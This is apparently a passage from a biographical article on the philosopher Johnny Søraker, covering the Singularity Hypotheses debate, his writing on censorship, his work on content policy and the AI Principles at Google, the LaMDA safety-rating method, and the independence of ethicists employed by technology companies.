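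Nineteen essays follow the overview, and seventeen of them have one or two short replies, often from someone with opposing views. For example, Dennis Bray doubts that copying the brain's neurons and synapses would be enough to emulate it. Randal Koene, who hopes to see minds run on other hardware, wrote the reply.

The sharpest disagreement in the book is over *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, an essay by the futurist Theodore Modis. Modis argues that technologies grow along S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off, and he expects computing to do the same. His main target is Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, who dates it to about 2045. The editors printed replies from Kurzweil and from Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who did much to popularise the idea. Kurzweil had already accepted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*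 that individual technologies level off, but he argued that a new one takes over each time and keeps the overall trend going. He and Modis could therefore agree about every past S-curve and still disagree about whether another will always follow. Modis's forecast is easy to test, so his sceptical essay illustrates the book's method better than some of the contributions from believers do.

### Reception and where the conjecture stands

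*Singularity Hypotheses* came out in April 2013, and most of the early praise comes from Springer's page for the book, where the publisher chose which comments to print. Several of the people quoted liked the format. Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, wrote that the replies "keep the discussion honest". Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was pleased that the singularity had finally become an acceptable subject for research. David Wood, of the London Futurists, often disagreed with the contributors but saw the beginnings of a new field. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey praised the section on scepticism, and his one complaint was that nobody had considered whether the necessary kind of self-improvement might be provably impossible.

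Akop Nazaretyan later published a four-page review of the volume in *Minds and Machines* (Nazaretyan 2014). He had just published a book in Russian on forecasting the world's future from "mega-history" and complexity theory.

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the conjecture's most thorough critics, still uses the overview's definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. On this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in history. Thorstad chooses general intelligence as the quantity and disputes the claim about growth. He points out that rapid growth often stops, and that in a famous model from 1960 the world's population becomes infinite in 2026. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but only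 because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

By late 2026 AI systems were doing some of the work of AI research. Machines were therefore helping to build better machines, as the conjecture requires, but this does not answer Thorstad's objection. The conjecture also requires progress to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a few years of rapid progress cannot establish that it will.

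## Google: from content policy to AI ethics

In a 2006 article, published more than ten years before he joined Google, Søraker opposed widespread regulation and surveillance online and looked for arguments that people from different cultures could accept.

### Arguments for people who disagree

The usual case against censorship appeals to a right to free speech or to a theory of democracy, so it does little to persuade anyone who rejects either. Søraker wanted to add what he called pragmatic arguments, which depend as little as possible on the values of one culture or the assumptions of one discipline. An official who doesn't care about free speech might still oppose a filter because it slows down the network or cuts local firms off from foreign customers. Pragmatic arguments are meant to support the same conclusion as the philosophical ones, so that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing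 about the reasons for it. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

Such an agreement can break down if the facts behind it change. If engineers built a filter that blocked only criticism of the government and let commerce through, the official would have no reason left to object, while a believer in free speech would object more than before. China has since built a huge internet industry under heavy censorship, which makes economic arguments of this kind look weaker than they did in 2006.

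Two years later, in *Global freedom of expression within nontextual frameworks*, Soraker (2008) suggested that technology might make censorship harder, regardless of what governments thought. Undemocratic states could control the internet through internet service providers, which were heavily regulated. But users were increasingly putting material on services such as YouTube, Second Life and Wikipedia, much of it in forms other than text, and governments found this difficult to monitor accurately. Søraker thought power over what people could say might therefore pass to the organisations running these services, which were more likely to uphold freedom of expression.

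Some of this is now out of date. A government can block a whole service, as China did with YouTube in 2009, and software can now search speech and video far better than it could in 2008. But he was right to expect private intermediaries to gain power over speech. Google already owned YouTube when he wrote the paper, and nine years later he went to work on Google's content policy.

### Drawing lines in Trust and Safety

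Søraker left Twente to become a policy specialist in Google's Trust & Safety department. In April 2018 he came back to give a lecture about the job. According to Reyes, Søraker had to make sure Google's policies and enforcement guidelines were clear enough to protect users from hateful or harmful content.

One of his examples came from the shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, two months earlier. Conspiracy theorists claimed that the massacre was a hoax and that the surviving students were "crisis actors". Søraker pointed out that being called an actor is not necessarily bad, but he thought that saying it to someone whose best friends had just been killed was about as bad as using a racial slur. A list of forbidden words would not have caught this, because the word became an insult only after the shooting, and only when people used it about the survivors.

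He considered this a natural job for a philosopher, since philosophers ask whether the categories people use are justifiable. But many of the differences are gradual. There is no obvious line between political dissent and hate speech, yet a moderator still has to leave a post up or take it down. Søraker had faced a similar problem in his papers on humans and machines, but there he could fill a table with placeholders and invite readers to dispute them. A policy specialist has to choose an answer and revise it when the politics change.

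Engineers also have to be able to build the answer into software. Søraker's example was "Napalm girl", the 1972 photograph of a naked Vietnamese child fleeing an attack, which Facebook had removed under its rule against pictures of naked minors. The moderators had described the picture accurately, and the rule was clear. Facebook later reversed the decision because of the photograph's political importance, but by then, Søraker said, the algorithm had already learned to treat it as forbidden. He asked his audience to imagine telling engineers to write a program that removes all pictures of naked minors except those with historical value.

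Some of this difficulty has gone, because a current AI model can recognise the photograph and explain why it matters, which the software of 2018 could not do. Someone still has to decide how much historical importance is enough for an exception, and whether the exception should also cover a not yet well-known picture from a current war.

Søraker said that technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter "should not be the arbiters of epistemological or moral truths", and he did not want them to decide such questions by themselves. But he acknowledged that they make these decisions all the time, and his own job was to help Google make them. He also acknowledged that the decisions involve compromises and political choices.

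This can be defended, because posts arrive every second and somebody has to deal with them while societies work out who should be in charge. But Søraker's remedy, according to Reyes, was for companies and universities to work together, and a company that takes advice from professors still makes the final decision. His 2008 paper had compared private companies favorably with undemocratic governments. In 2018 he set them a harder test by asking whether they should decide alone at all.

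### The AI Principles and the people who applied them

In 2020 Søraker became an AI ethicist, with the job of applying Google's AI Principles. Google had faced an outcry over its part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy organisation EPIC, Google responded by letting the contract lapse and developing the principles. The 2018 version listed things Google would not build. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes some of them: technologies likely to cause "overall harm", weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms.

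Google set up a central Responsible Innovation team in the same year to hold the rest of the company to these commitments, as Wu (2022) explains in the company blog interview *Hear what Google's first Responsible Innovation intern learned*. The team ran AI Principles Reviews, in which staff assessed proposals for new AI research and applications. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded the team. According to Google's profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team drew on specialists in fields including ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice.

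Søraker worked on this team. Techleap's undated speaker biography, *Johnny Soraker*, describes the team as responsible for aligning "every AI product launch" with the principles. It says he led researchers who tried to anticipate risks and worked with product teams on ways to reduce them. Nordiske Mediedager lists him as team lead for Foundational Research, Ethics & SocioTechnology (FoREST), with much the same duties. A Google video, *Working together to build AI responsibly*, gives his title as AI Principles Ethicist.

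These are all descriptions by Google or by conferences introducing a speaker, and none of them names a product that he changed or stopped.

### LaMDA

The research paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) gives a better idea of what applying the principles could involve. LaMDA was a family of language models that Google built for conversation. The largest had 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper has sixty authors, including Søraker and Ray Kurzweil, who had defended the singularity in the volume Søraker co-edited. With so many authors, Søraker's name on the paper doesn't show that any particular idea in it was his.

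The researchers derived more detailed safety objectives from two aims in the AI Principles: preventing unintended harm, and keeping the model from introducing unfair bias or worsening existing bias. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, then held about 8,000 conversations with the model, containing 48,000 turns. Their instructions were to chat naturally, bring up sensitive topics, or try to make the model violate the objectives.

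Other crowdworkers judged whether each response violated each objective, answering yes, no or maybe. A response counted as safe if at least two of three raters answered no on every objective. The researchers used the ratings to train LaMDA to predict how safe a response was. When someone wrote to the model, it drafted several replies, discarded those with a predicted safety score below a threshold, and chose among the rest by quality.

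The researchers tested the result on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. Making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did little for safety on its own. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, because a model trained only to predict text learns from harmful text as well as harmless text. Larger models became much safer when they also had the safety training, but they were still far behind crowdworkers who replied to the same prompts.

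Under the two-of-three rule, a response can count as safe even though all three raters object to it. Suppose one rater finds it violent, another finds it prejudiced, and the third thinks it gives dangerous medical advice. Each objective still gets two votes for "no violation". The rule also allows two raters who miss an allusion to outvote one who understands it. For example, two raters who had never heard of the Parkland conspiracy theory would see no harm in a reply that called a survivor an actor.

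In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues admit that combining all the objectives in one score makes it hard to tell them apart or give some more weight than others. They also admit that the objectives reflect the norms of American society, and all the conversations they used for safety training were in English. The paper does not solve this problem. Søraker had worried about such problems since his article on pragmatic arguments, and he and Brey had warned in 2007 about devices built around the habits of one culture.

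LaMDA is now of historical interest, but training a model on people's judgements of its answers became standard practice. Developers who use this method commonly find it difficult to decide whose judgements to use.

### What became of the team and the principles

In early 2024 Gennai suddenly left the Responsible Innovation team, and Google moved 90 per cent of the team's staff to trust and safety, within its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted that the company could still meet its aims for responsible AI. Søraker had started in trust and safety in 2017, but his biographies don't show whether he went back there with his colleagues or where in the company FoREST belongs.

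A year later, on 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of the principles without the list of things it would not build. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the new version, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

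When reporters asked about the change, a spokesperson referred them to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) quotes their argument that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. EPIC objected that the new wording was vague enough to let Google pursue military weapons and surveillance.

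This is a large change for someone who reviews products against the principles. Under the old text, a reviewer who concluded that a product was a weapon could say that Google had promised not to make it. Now the reviewer has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, and colleagues may weigh them differently. The old list also left room for argument, since people can dispute what a technology's "principal purpose" is, but the product team could not negotiate away the ban itself.

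Søraker probably spoke publicly about Google's approach three months after the change. His talk at Nordic Media Days in Bergen was to cover how Google approaches responsible AI and how journalists and audiences should treat AI-generated content. The abstract, Nordiske Mediedager's *Responsible AI, AI-generated Media, and the Necessity of Human Judgment*, gives a Thursday but no year. The talk was most likely in 2025, which would make the date 8 May, since Nordiske Mediedager's *NMD25 Rapport* (2025) lists that year's conference as opening on Wednesday 7 May.

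According to the abstract, human judgment, critical thinking, emotional intelligence, creativity and lived experience "remain indispensable" for developing AI responsibly and for making and using AI-generated media. Søraker adds that a future dominated by AI should make human judgment more significant.

This could mean that people will continue to judge better than machines, or that people should make certain decisions however good machines become. The first claim gets harder to defend each year as AI improves. The second fits what he said about the Napalm girl photograph, where the difficulty was partly that software could not understand history and partly that somebody had to be responsible for the choice. It could remain true even as AI improves, but it needs an argument about responsibility that isn't in the abstract.

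The FoREST position is Søraker's latest on record, and no public source found for 2026 gives his current post. Google still reviews its products before launch. In *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), the company writes that its AI launches go through expert reviews to confirm that they meet "rigorous responsibility standards".

### Can an ethicist on the payroll be independent?

A technology company pays its ethicists' salaries, writes the standards, decides who hears their advice and can reorganise their team. Critics doubt that an ethicist in this position can stop a product the company badly wants to sell.

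The best-known case at Google is that of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who lost her job there in December 2020, the year Søraker became an AI ethicist. She had been in a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google maintained that she had resigned. Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, treats her departure as a firing and reports that Manyika called it "unfortunate" and thought the company could have handled it differently.

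Reorganisations can weaken a team without anyone losing a job. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind in September 2026 and into a division that also handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Nothing connects Søraker with this team, but the worry applies to any group like his, because people whose managers are responsible for the company's reputation with governments have a reason to play down risks.

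In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Google ethicists Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) argue that ethics work has to happen inside the company's teams. Technology moves faster than the law, they write, so engineers often work where no clear rule applies. They describe a company like Google as a network of largely independent teams, each of which makes many of its important choices in the first weeks of a project, before managers see a proposal. Review boards mostly come in when the design is already far along. Ethics courses for individuals aren't enough either, because someone who has taken one still has to persuade her colleagues, and a team may keep to a habit that most of its members privately dislike.

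Lange and colleagues therefore ran more than fifty workshops with whole teams in two years. They wanted engineers to notice how limited their view of a decision was and to imagine how the decision would look to others. Søraker is not among the authors, but two of them, Ben Zevenbergen and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also worked on the LaMDA paper.

This is a good argument for having ethicists inside the company. An outsider who first reads about a product on launch day can criticise it but can't redesign it. The argument doesn't show that insiders are independent, and Lange and colleagues say they are making a conceptual case and have not tested whether the workshops work. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on seventy workshops, discloses that all seven authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind during the research, and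 that three still do and own stock in its parent company. The disclosure is proper, but it also illustrates the critics' point, since the people who know most about how ethics works inside Google are usually people Google has paid.

Søraker's remedy in 2018 was to bring in outsiders, and Google has done some of this. In the video that calls him AI Principles Ethicist, he sits at a round table with two people from Principia, an outside partner, and the founder of a company called Beautifulplaces.ai. But Google chose the guests, and they had no power to decide anything. Outsiders with access to the reviews and freedom to publish what they found would answer the objection better, especially if they could report cases in which an ethicist said no and the company gave up money because of it. The Responsible Innovation team did publish a business school case study with Berkeley's Haas School. The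 team's intern, who was working on more, told Wu it was the team's first. Such case studies can show how a review works, though a company that selects its own cases has little reason to include the ones where it overruled its ethicists.
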